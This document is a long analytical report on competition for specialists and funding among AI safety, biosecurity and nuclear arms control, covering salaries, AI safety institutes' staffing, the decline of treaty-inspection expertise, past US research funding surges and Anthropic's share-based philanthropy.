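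For public institutes, the pay system is a bigger obstacle to raising salaries than the cost. Raising pay from £90,000 to £315,000 for the 75 people McAleese counted at UK AISI would cost about £17m a year, which a large foundation could afford. But a foundation has no simple way to raise a civil servant's salary. The government works around its own pay scale with a technical allowance that roughly doubles base pay, but this still leaves a wide gap.

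### Biologists and nuclear specialists have a new bidder

Biotechnology companies compete with public health agencies and think tanks for biologists. Weapons laboratories and their contractors compete with think tanks for people who understand nuclear weapons. AI companies now recruit both kinds of specialist to stop people from using AI models to make weapons.

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for jobs of this kind, including an analyst for radiological and nuclear harms, though some concern fraud or hacking. Pay was in the mid to upper $200,000s. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that a chemical weapons and explosives policy job at Anthropic paid $245,000 to $285,000 and required at least five years' experience. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an Anthropic manager for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats at $375,000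 to $455,000. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios.

Donors control only part of the pay on the other side. They can't set salaries at a public health agency or a weapons laboratory, so any gap between those employers and industry is for governments to close. Think tanks and university groups, however, depend largely on grants, and for them the sum is easy to work out:

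yearly cost of matching = number of specialists × (outside salary − present salary)

Suppose 50 nuclear specialists at think tanks earn $120,000 each and an AI company would pay them $270,000. Matching that offer would cost an extra $7.5m a year, or 28% of all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. With the same pay gap, matching offers for 200 biosecurity specialists would cost an extra $30m a year, about a fifth of the $150m that Coefficient Giving had granted to biosecurity by September 2026. A biosecurity donor could therefore match the offers with difficulty, but nuclear donors would have to give up much of their other work.

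The $120,000 is the weakest number in this calculation. A donor could replace it with actual pay from the tax forms that Kidd used, which also cover think tanks, though mainly their senior staff. Comparing pay in biotechnology with pay in public health, or pay at a weapons laboratory with pay at a think tank, needs more care because the jobs differ. The pay of an engineer who runs a vaccine production line may be a poor guide to what a pandemic policy analyst could earn elsewhere.

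Matching every offer would also be wasteful. AI companies cannot hire 250 people into a few dozen vacancies, and most specialists in treaty law or hospital preparedness don't have the skills these companies want. A donor would do better to reserve money to retain the few senior people who receive offers and train others, although colleagues who learn of the raises may ask for the same.

### When a company hire is a loss

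Some people in AI safety count every move to a company as a loss, and others count a move to a company's safety team as a gain. Both can be right, depending on who fills the posts on each side:

net effect = (the person's safety work at the company − what the company's next choice would have done) − (the person's work in the old job − what their replacement does)

Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful safety work a year at a nonprofit and would do 12 at a company, whose second choice would have done 9. If the researcher moves, the company gains 3 units. If the nonprofit finds a replacement who does 9 units, it loses 1, and the field gains 2 overall. If it can't find a replacement, it loses 10, and the field loses 7. Most junior researchers are easy to replace, because employers turn away so many able applicants. Senior researchers who supervise others are hard to replace, and the field's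 loss is larger than in this example because their trainees also lose a mentor.

Sometimes the company job involves no safety work, or speeds up the development of more dangerous systems. The first bracket is then zero or negative, and any move by a hard-to-replace person is a loss. It isn't always clear from the job title whether this is the case. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* would decide how the company's models respond to requests about chemical synthesis or pathogens, reducing risk "without unnecessarily restricting beneficial research". That is safety work, but the company also needs it to sell its product to laboratories. OpenAI would have hired somebody anyway, so the effect of taking the job depends on how much better this person is than the next candidate. For jobs that call for experience with nerve agents or warheads, the next candidate may be much worse.

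Companies can offer researchers access that nonprofits cannot. Anthropic's alignment staff assess new models before release and can run experiments on systems that outsiders have not yet seen. However, they cannot provide an outside check on their employer. METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and it says in a job advertisement that its work led several leading companies to set up their own evaluation teams. METR has a reason to overstate its influence there, but if the claim is even partly true, hiring METR's best researchers into those teams could weaken the organization that prompted companies to create them.

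Company staff may also donate money. Anthropic offers to match some of its employees' donations of shares. A researcher who earned $1m and gave away $200,000 a year could fund a nonprofit colleague at the 2023 level of $178,000. 80,000 Hours' looser test compares a person's direct work with what they could donate from another job. By that test, the company job might be the better choice if the nonprofit could find someone to hire.

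Whether a move like this takes someone out of their field can depend on the field. The Opportunities Board listed the job of weapons-threat manager at Anthropic under both AI safety and biosecurity, which is reasonable because the job is meant to stop AI from helping to cause a pandemic. A virologist who took it would still be working on biosecurity. But a warhead inspection specialist who became an analyst of nuclear misuse would be helping to prevent terrorism and no longer preparing for the next arms control treaty.

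### Treaty and biosecurity experts in AI governance

AI governance, the work of setting rules for AI systems and their developers, needs people who have dealt with dangerous technology before. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* says nuclear experts could help build norms, design institutions and verify that others keep their promises. It notes that some people doubt whether nuclear models can be copied directly. Biosecurity experts know the related problem of controlling knowledge and equipment that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

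Not all nuclear arms control experience carries over to AI. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues that AI fits poorly with treaties, which restrict things that states can define, limit and monitor. An inspector can count missile launchers, but AI may matter most through the systems it changes, such as a country's route to a nuclear weapon, and nobody can count those. A former inspector would therefore bring experience of how governments evade commitments and what evidence a rival will accept, more than a method to copy. That experience is useful mainly to people writing agreements between states, and less so to someone drafting rules for a company's chatbot.

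People can give much of this help without changing jobs. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which works on nuclear risk among other subjects, held a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that the participants discussed how to apply the lessons of the nuclear age to AI, how AI tools might reduce nuclear risks, and the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists who spend a few days on such questions take little time away from their own field.

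Recruitment by AI organisations is easier to document than permanent moves. Besides the company posts, UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026) sought a scientist for the institute's chemical and biological team, with applications due by 6 September 2026. Vacancies show whom an organisation wants to hire, but not who got the job or where they worked before. Axios concluded from Anthropic's and OpenAI's vacancies that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government", but gave no count of people who had left government.

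A useful count of people moving from arms control or biosecurity into AI would start from the staff lists of AI governance bodies and company safety teams, and record each person's previous employer and years of experience. It would separate people who had left jobs in those fields from people who had only studied them, and full-time moves from consulting. It would also record whether the old employer filled the post, because ten departures from a ministry that replaced all ten would matter less than two from a small institute that then closed its verification programme.

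Losing experts to AI could be serious for nuclear policy, where a few people hold much of the practical knowledge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has started a fellowship to pass on what senior arms control experts know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability*, an essay by one of the fellows, says the first group had 20 early- and mid-career members. If senior experts leave for AI before teaching these fellows, their knowledge will be hard to recover, even with more money.

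Whether now is a good time for nuclear experts to change fields depends on the prospects for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, and that negotiators had removed all mention of AI from the draft. With few negotiations under way, an experienced negotiator may have little to do in the nuclear field for several years and could be useful elsewhere. But if talks resume, governments will need people who remember how the last treaty worked. Working part-time in another field, or taking a secondment with a guaranteed return, would keep both options open with little downside.

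In biosecurity, the trade-off seems better for people who move to work on AI and biology together, because they still reduce biological risk. The defences that lose people are those that have little to do with AI, such as disinfecting indoor air or monitoring wastewater. An extra dollar for those defences achieves less if the people who would run the projects are writing safety tests for AI models.

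### 80,000 Hours concentrates on advanced AI

Career advice can affect which of the three fields people choose before they compare salaries. In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation said it was plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence the result before laws and norms became fixed. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well along with everything else.

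The change affected new work more than existing work. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, though perhaps less prominently, and its job board still listed jobs outside AI but with a higher bar. It expected to publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future and to do little or no research into careers in other areas. It made an exception for subjects where AI adds to the danger, and said it would still advise on biosecurity in a world with very advanced AI. Its advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI.

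80,000 Hours acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected as a result, and suggested that somebody might start an organisation to give careers advice on biosecurity and nuclear security where these don't overlap with AI.

A reader whom 80,000 Hours addressed as Rocky supported its new focus on AI but wanted that work to have a separate name. She said the original site had 13 years of refinement, high search rankings and readers' trust, which smaller projects could not soon replace. She also argued that the organisation's forecast was a reason to keep advising on other risks, because if very advanced AI is five years away, nuclear and pandemic specialists need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

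80,000 Hours agreed that this work remained important. It said it had updated its nuclear and biosecurity material the year before and now had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. It added that a separate AI site remained possible, but that the existing site did not convey how urgent it believed the problem to be. This reply addresses the charge of indifference better than the argument about timing. Someone choosing a career in 2025 would take several years to become a senior nuclear expert, so new recruits could do little by 2030, but better advice could still have helped people already in the field choose their next job.

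Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader approach if short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a set amount or models failed a set test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong and revisit its priorities after 2025. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a later decision to continue is based on evidence or habit.

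A broader criticism was that 80,000 Hours had declared the comparison of causes finished. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but an adviser whose readers hold different views has more reason than a single charity to keep several goals open.

Without figures from before and after March 2025, any estimate of how much 80,000 Hours' new policy reduced applications to biosecurity and nuclear jobs is conjecture. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Rocky gave one in their exchange. The effect could be small, since the old articles stayed up and many arms control experts enter the field through universities, the military or government. For example, if a nuclear fellowship received 300 applications a year, 60 of them from people who had found it through 80,000 Hours, and the new policy halved that group, the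 fellowship would lose 30 applicants. Perhaps one or two of them would have been selected, which could still matter in a field that trains 20 people at a time.

80,000 Hours could supply much of the missing evidence. It should have records of how many readers clicked on biosecurity and nuclear vacancies each month, how many of these vacancies it listed, and what people who asked for advice intended to work on. Fellowships and think tanks could add the number and quality of the applications they received and how applicants heard about them. A fall in clicks alone would prove little, because clicks would also fall if the job board raised its standards and left out weaker jobs.

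Applications to AI programmes would probably have risen without 80,000 Hours, because AI was constantly in the news. Comparing organisations in the same field would be a better test of the effect of career advice. If nuclear and biosecurity programmes that had relied on 80,000 Hours for recruits lost applicants after the change, while similar programmes that recruited through universities did not, career advice would be the most likely explanation. The same records would show whether the lost applicants went to AI safety.

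## Government agencies as employers, and the ageing of nuclear expertise

Career advice and better pay can draw more people towards public service, but governments decide whom they may hire, at what salary and for how long. Since 2023, they have built new AI agencies and filled many technical posts with people already trained by companies and universities. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, governments produce much of the expertise themselves by having officials negotiate treaties and carry out inspections. If that work stops, they can't recruit replacements from industry.

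### How large the UK institute is, and what limits its pay

The UK AI Security Institute, announced in November 2023 by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, is the largest of the new bodies. Its undated advertisement for a new leader, *Director AISI*, gives a staff of about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The annual accounts of the science and technology department that runs the institute also report over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which probably leaves out policy and operations staff.

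According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the institute received £240m in 2025 and spends about £66m a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced another £120m without giving a period. If spread over four years, this would raise the annual budget by 45%.

The civil service pay system still limits salaries more than the budget does. For example, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026, lists the same base salary, £74,605, for the top two grades. Only a larger technical allowance lifts the highest grade to £145,000. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, so it is about £21,600 for both grades.

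Many people accept the lower pay anyway. The New York Times reported that many UK AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. UK AISI says its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such colleagues and access to unreleased models probably attract other researchers.

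Headcounts don't show how many people leave. If technical staff at the AI Security Institute stay for two years on average, it has to hire about 50 a year to maintain a staff of 100, and if they stay for four years it has to hire 25. Its managers are evidently worried about retention, since the job advert *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* sought someone to work on pay, reward and retention. The salary was £44,620, less than a third of the institute's maximum pay for technical staff.

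### What let the institute hire quickly

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work within a week of applying. The law lets the commission make exceptions to open competition where the needs of the civil service justify them.

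The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission then approved a class of appointments in advance instead of judging each one separately. The institute could recruit a small number of specialists without open competition if the roles met agreed conditions and each candidate passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it used the exception, and the commission then allowed more such appointments. Other organisations now use the same method.

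The commission was describing its own success and did not publish how many people the institute hired this way or how long each appointment took. The exception probably explains how the institute recruited some scarce specialists early on, but not how it reached 200 staff. Ordinary applicants for the programme manager job still had to go through a screening interview, a work test, three more interviews and then security clearance.

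The institute also had more freedom over whom it hired and what it paid. Its programme manager job is outside the standard pay framework for government technologists, and it may be able to accept applicants of any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break AI models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American. A government that copied the salaries without these freedoms would probably hire more slowly.

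### The American centre and the European office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a much smaller budget, about $10m this year according to The New York Times. Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of AI safety staff implies that about ten people worked there. Redwood Research, a private laboratory, will receive about three and a half times CAISI's budget each year from its latest Coefficient Giving grant.

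American officials have acknowledged the shortage. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to give the centre (CAISI) a permanent legal basis, thought it probably needed close to $100m a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told lawmakers that more resources would help. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed an additional $17m for AI in its fiscal 2027 budget slides. Even if Congress approved all of it and NIST gave it all to CAISI, the centre would have only about a quarter of what Obernolte suggested.

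The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. If the reports are correct, the centre may also have become less attractive to researchers who want other scientists to read and check their work.

Outside money could help CAISI indirectly, by paying the salaries of experts who work there. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs. Guest researchers usually stay on another employer's payroll, so a university or nonprofit could lend CAISI someone the centre could not afford to hire. The UK institute accepts secondments too. These arrangements need strict rules if the lender also takes money from AI companies.

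The European AI Office is larger but has struggled to fill its specialist posts. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Other counts of that unit were slightly lower by August 2026, when the office gained powers to demand access to models and fine their developers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, gave 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cited the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, who estimated that the unit had about 35 people and thought the work would probably need more than 150.

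AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but the existing unit is about that size, so AP may have been describing current staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is better evidence of growth. The Commission expects about 40 vacancies during 2027 for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, if the budget allows. If half of them went to the safety unit, it would grow from about 40 people to 60. Adding 20 a year, it would not reach Touzet's 150 until mid-2032.

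These are one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years at most. Even if nobody left early, keeping 40 such posts filled would take about seven new hires a year. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test. The Commission adds anyone who expresses interest to a database and may or may not call them.

Dagens PS blames the slow recruitment largely on rigid EU pay scales. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax on these, so a specialist at the top of the range might take home about as much as mid-grade staff at the UK institute. Pay therefore better explains the trouble filling senior posts than the whole delay. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed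 Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

The office attracted good specialists despite these problems. Transformer names early recruits from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, and reports that the Commission hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The hire from the UK institute was a loss to the UK government. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission still faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

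| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about 10 in September 2025, implied by McAleese's count | over 140, with 35 to just over 40 on the most powerful models |
| Money | about £66m a year, plus a new £120m | about $10m a year | part of the Commission's budget |
| How specialists join | open competition, with exceptions for scarce skills | federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements | contracts lasting up to six years, for EU citizens |

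High turnover hurts all three, but they can recover as long as companies and universities keep training people in the skills they need. A researcher who returns to industry after two years may also come back later with newer knowledge.

### Biosecurity has new public employers competing with old ones

Public money for AI also creates jobs in biosecurity. HM Treasury announced £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100m is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The other £65m is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200m in model credits, which can replace some spending on software but can't cover salaries. If the laboratory spent a quarter of its £100m on staff over five years, at £120,000 a year per person including overheads, it could employ about 40 people.

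Those 40 would have to come from a small group of people whom other new employers also want to hire. The UK AI Security Institute's staff includes weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The New York Times, so some specialists have already moved from the older fields into AI. The European Commission is looking for people with expertise in both AI and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. For the next few years, a new laboratory may mostly hire biosecurity experts away from other jobs that are also useful.

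Older public agencies have the opposite problem when governments cut them. US federal rules generally protect permanent staff with long service, so layoffs tend to remove the newest people first. Suppose an agency has 1,000 specialists, of whom 300 are under 35 and 300 are over 55. If it dismisses 200 people, nearly all of them under 35, and the oldest 300 retire over the next decade, it will have 500 left, only about 100 of them from the group that should have replaced the retirees. Early retirement offers instead remove older staff who could have trained the younger ones.

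Reversing the cuts doesn't undo all of this. An agency that invites dismissed staff back is most likely to lose those with the best offers elsewhere, and those who return have learned that the job is insecure. Headcount may recover within months while the agency still lacks someone who knows how its laboratories and state health departments work together in an outbreak. Such a loss may not show up in public staff totals, so a useful record would track individuals' speciality, years of service and where they went.

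Private donors could employ some of the people who leave. Coefficient Giving had granted $150m to biosecurity this year by about September. If all of it went to former officials, it would pay 750 of them for a year at $200,000 each, including overheads. They could develop detection methods or study past outbreaks, but they would lose the powers and access that came with the job, such as confidential case reports and the authority to act on them. A foundation can preserve scientific skill outside government more easily than the working relationships that an emergency response depends on.

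### Who still has experience of making treaties

Nuclear arms control depends on a few people with long careers, and the dates of past treaties show where gaps in expertise will appear. Someone who was 35 when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 is now 70, and someone who was 35 when the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 is 51. Most people who negotiated with the Soviet Union have therefore passed the usual retirement age, while the youngest members of the New START teams could work for about 15 more years.

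The number of experienced people a government could call on at short notice matters most. If 100 people have first-hand experience of treaty work and 6% of them retire or change fields each year, 54 will remain after ten years and 29 after 20. If recruitment by AI organisations raised the yearly loss to 10%, only 35 would remain after ten years and 12 after 20. People can join this group only through new treaty work. Actual staff records might show higher or lower losses, since some negotiators advise governments into their seventies and others leave in their forties.

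### What an inspector or negotiator learns on the job

New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An American team at a Russian missile base could choose one deployed missile and check that it carried the number of warheads Russia had declared. The Russians could keep the warheads covered, so the inspectors counted objects without seeing the weapons themselves. A newcomer can read the rules for these inspections.

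The written rules are less helpful when something looks odd. An inspector has to judge whether a delay at the gate is ordinary disorganisation or a sign that the hosts are hiding something, and whether to settle an unclear count on the spot or record it as a dispute. Inspectors also have to avoid complaining so often that they could damage the inspections, or so rarely that they could let a violation pass. American staff also hosted Russian inspectors, and had to prove American compliance without revealing secrets that the treaty didn't require them to show. People get better at these judgements by making them beside experienced colleagues.

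Negotiators learn in a similar way. A treaty's final text doesn't show which demands the other side was always willing to drop, or which offers a delegation considered and never made. Archives contain some of this, but much of it may stay classified for decades. A former negotiator can explain how a compromise came about and why a more obvious one failed. But much of what they know is about particular people in Moscow who are also retiring, so it becomes less useful even if somebody records it carefully.

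There is a good argument that governments can rebuild these skills when they need them, but a government starting again in the 2030s might have the money and too few people with the right background. The United States had almost no experience of on-site inspections in the Soviet Union when it signed the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, yet it set up an inspection agency in early 1988 and had teams at work that summer. The agency could draw on a large Cold War workforce of Russian speakers, missile specialists and arms control officials.

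### Whether the end of New START ended the training

Much of the practical training had stopped before New START expired in February 2026. The pandemic interrupted inspections under the treaty in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the two countries then stopped exchanging the data that officials had used to follow each other's forces. An inspector who was 30 at the last inspections is now about 36 and has not practised that part of the job since.

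New START's expiry still matters, because until then a political decision could have restarted inspections under rules that both sides had accepted. Now they would first have to negotiate a new agreement. Some of the negotiators might remember New START, but each year of delay makes that less likely, and junior staff gain no experience of such negotiations in the meantime.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, using accounts, seals, cameras and visits. Diplomats still meet at conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These jobs teach people how to handle reluctant hosts and draft language that many governments can accept, but not how to count another country's deployed warheads, the skill most specific to agreements such as New START.

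### The fellowship as a test of private money

The arms control fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies addresses this loss most directly. In a field that loses six of its 100 experienced people a year, the fellowship's first 20 members would more than replace a year's departures in number. They would not have the same experience, but they could learn why past negotiators made particular choices and would know whom to ask.

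Keeping people in the field would cost more than teaching them, and nuclear philanthropy is too small to pay the salaries of several groups. Mid-career fellows who already have government jobs may be the best investment, because donors don't have to pay their salaries.

A funder could judge the programme around 2031 by counting how many of the 20 fellows still work on arms control, and how many hold a security clearance or could get one quickly. It could also ask former inspectors to run a mock inspection with the fellows and compare their judgements with those of beginners who had only read the manuals. If the fellows did no better, the programme would have taught them little that they could not have learned from documents. If they did much better but few had stayed in the field, donors should fund jobs before another class.

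Private money can probably keep a small group of arms control specialists ready for about a decade, while people who worked on New START are still available to teach them. It can't give the group inspections to carry out or authority to negotiate. When governments want these specialists, the speed of hiring will also matter. The UK AI Security Institute recruited outsiders quickly, partly because a regulator agreed in advance on how to make exceptions. A foreign ministry could prepare a similar arrangement for arms control specialists before talks begin.

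## What happened when large sums arrived quickly

Governments and foundations sometimes raise a budget much faster than anyone can train the people to spend it. The United States did this twice around the turn of the century. It doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, and after 2001 it greatly expanded biodefence, the part of biosecurity that deals with deliberate attacks. Enough time has passed to see what the money achieved in both cases and what went wrong. AI safety funding is now surging too, though most of the largest sums people expect have not yet reached anyone who could use them.

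### American biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Congress reacted within months. Annual biodefence spending at the NIH's infectious disease institute rose from well under $100m to roughly $1.5bn by 2004.

The government got results fastest where a product already existed. Within a few years it had bought enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, because manufacturers knew how to make it. Its attempt to buy a new anthrax vaccine failed. In 2004 it agreed to pay $877m for 75 million doses from VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never brought a vaccine to market. After VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a clinical trial deadline, the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Payment was due on delivery, so the main loss was two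 years rather than the $877m.

Laboratories took even longer. Before 2001 the United States had five laboratories at biosafety level 4, the level required for pathogens such as Ebola virus. By 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 15 that were open, under construction or planned. Boston University won federal money for one in 2003 and finished the building in 2008, but residents' lawsuits and regulators' requests for more safety studies delayed level 4 research there until 2018.

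The auditors also found that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories existed or how much risk they posed in total. More laboratories meant more people, some of them new to the work, handling dangerous pathogens. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university did not report the infection, although the law required it to. The government suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens in 2007, and the university later paid a $1m penalty.

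The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, giving more people access to anthrax increased the risk of an attack by an insider, which was part of the risk that the programme aimed to reduce.

The surge also moved scientists from one subject to another. An experienced microbiologist can switch from common bacteria to anthrax within one grant cycle, but a new one needs about a decade of training, so a sudden increase in funding mostly redirects existing microbiologists. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH's director, complaining that grants for research on likely bioweapons had risen steeply while grants for research on other bacteria had fallen. NIH leaders answered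 that most of the biodefence money was new and that it also helped research on ordinary infections. Both sides could be right, because when the number of researchers is limited, new money for one subject still draws them away from others.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH's budget rose from about $13.6bn in 1998 to $27.1bn in 2003, an increase of roughly 15% a year. Growth then almost stopped, and within a few years the budget was falling behind inflation.

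Universities had hired staff and put up buildings, expecting the growth to continue. They sent the NIH about 24,000 applications for research project grants in 1998, 35,000 in 2003 and 46,000 in 2006. Because new applicants took up the extra money, the success rate was about 30% at the end of the doubling in 2003, compared with 31% in 1998. By 2006 it had fallen to about 20%.

Part of this fall follows from the way funders pay for grants that last several years. Suppose a budget grows by 15% a year and every grant pays out equally over four years. If the newest set of grants costs $100m a year, the three earlier sets cost $87m, $76m and $66m. If the budget then stays flat, the only money for new grants is the $66m freed when the oldest set expires, 34% less than the year before. The NIH had a smaller drop, partly because it still received small increases and trimmed the grants it was already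 paying. The number of awards fell by about an eighth between 2003 and 2006, and the rise in applications accounts for the rest of the drop in success rates.

The faster a funder's budget has grown, the more its money for new grants falls when growth stops, because it still has to pay for earlier grants. If the budget doubles every year and grants last three years, money for new grants falls by 75% in the first year without growth. Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown about sixfold in two years, and some of the largest last two or three years. A funder growing this quickly can avoid the drop if it sets aside the full cost of each grant at the start, but not if it pays for old grants out of each new year's income.

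Young scientists suffered most from the squeeze. Someone who started a doctorate in 1999 because biomedical research was growing would typically have looked for a first major grant around 2009, six years after the growth ended. They would have competed with established scientists who already had teams, data and a record of grants. The NIH later gave new investigators an easier funding threshold.

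The doubling was only one cause of the squeeze. The average age at which scientists with doctorates won their first major NIH grant had been rising since 1980, from the mid-30s to about 42 by the 2000s. Fieldhouse and Mertens' results on nondefence research suggest that the extra research still had value. But the squeeze supports Freeman and Van Reenen's recommendation of smooth growth, because the same total spread over ten years would have left fewer people training for jobs that did not appear.

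### Coefficient Giving's technical grants

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made about $40m of grants in 2024 and over $140m in 2025. The team tripled over about the same period, though it still had only three grant investigators in late 2025. Its staff say the impact per dollar stayed about the same.

If they are right, the team still had many good projects left to fund at $40m, but was missing them because it had too few staff to look for them. That would support the claim that the field has too few grantmakers. The foundation's own review of 2024 had concluded that it was spending too slowly on technical safety, partly because it struggled to hire senior people.

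A bigger team can also create projects that would not otherwise exist. Hazell (2026) describes his work on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Grantmakers there assess the proposals they receive, and they also look for gaps, write calls for proposals and persuade possible founders to start organisations. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund turned down or left waiting too long because nobody had time to assess them properly, and promising ideas for new projects left unexplored. He says even a week's look at a neglected topic could turn up good opportunities.

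But a funder's judgement of its own grants is weak evidence that their quality held steady. The team rates projects before the work happens, and most projects funded in 2025 have had little time to produce results. Raters also tend to compare each proposal with others they have seen recently, so if the average proposal got worse, their standards could fall too and the ratings would stay the same. The staff also have an interest in finding that quality held steady, because it supports their past decisions and their appeal for more colleagues.

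The field's headcount is another reason to doubt that impact per dollar stayed constant. That would have required the grants' total impact to grow 3.5-fold in a year, while McAleese's figures imply that technical staff grew by about 26%. Pay raises could not make up the difference, though more computing power or better-placed staff could make up some of it.

The foundation could test the claim by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of grants from both years, each two years after it was made and without knowing its date. It should look especially at the grants it came closest to rejecting, because another $100m would go to projects like those, and their quality can fall sharply while the average across all grants hardly changes.

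There is a case for hiring grantmakers even if returns diminish. If impact per dollar had halved, the larger programme would still have achieved 75% more than the smaller one. Two extra staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost 0.6% of the additional $100m. Whether the donor should have spent the $100m this way is a separate question, because at half the impact per dollar the money might have done more good in another cause.

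### What Anthropic's listing has promised

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5tn. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the sale could mean for charities. The company gave 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, to a new Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70bn at the offer price. The fund has no announced timetable for giving money away.

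Employees can pledge shares too, and about half do. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and those from newer staff one to one. TechCrunch estimated that the pledges were worth $23bn and the company's matching shares $53bn at $95 a share, close to where the stock traded early on its first day. With the Public Benefit Fund, the total came to about $156bn. Three trading days after the listing, the share price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to $144bn.

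Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own equity, worth about $112bn at the offer price. In its filing with the US securities regulator, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and no law would stop a founder from keeping the money. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge about $33bn lower in October, using the latest private share price. The increase since then came from the higher share price, and a fall in the price could reverse it just as quickly.

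Most of this money isn't available yet because holders face a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell their shares. It lasts up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027, but could end earlier if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. According to an Associated Press article carried by KSL, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, although they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

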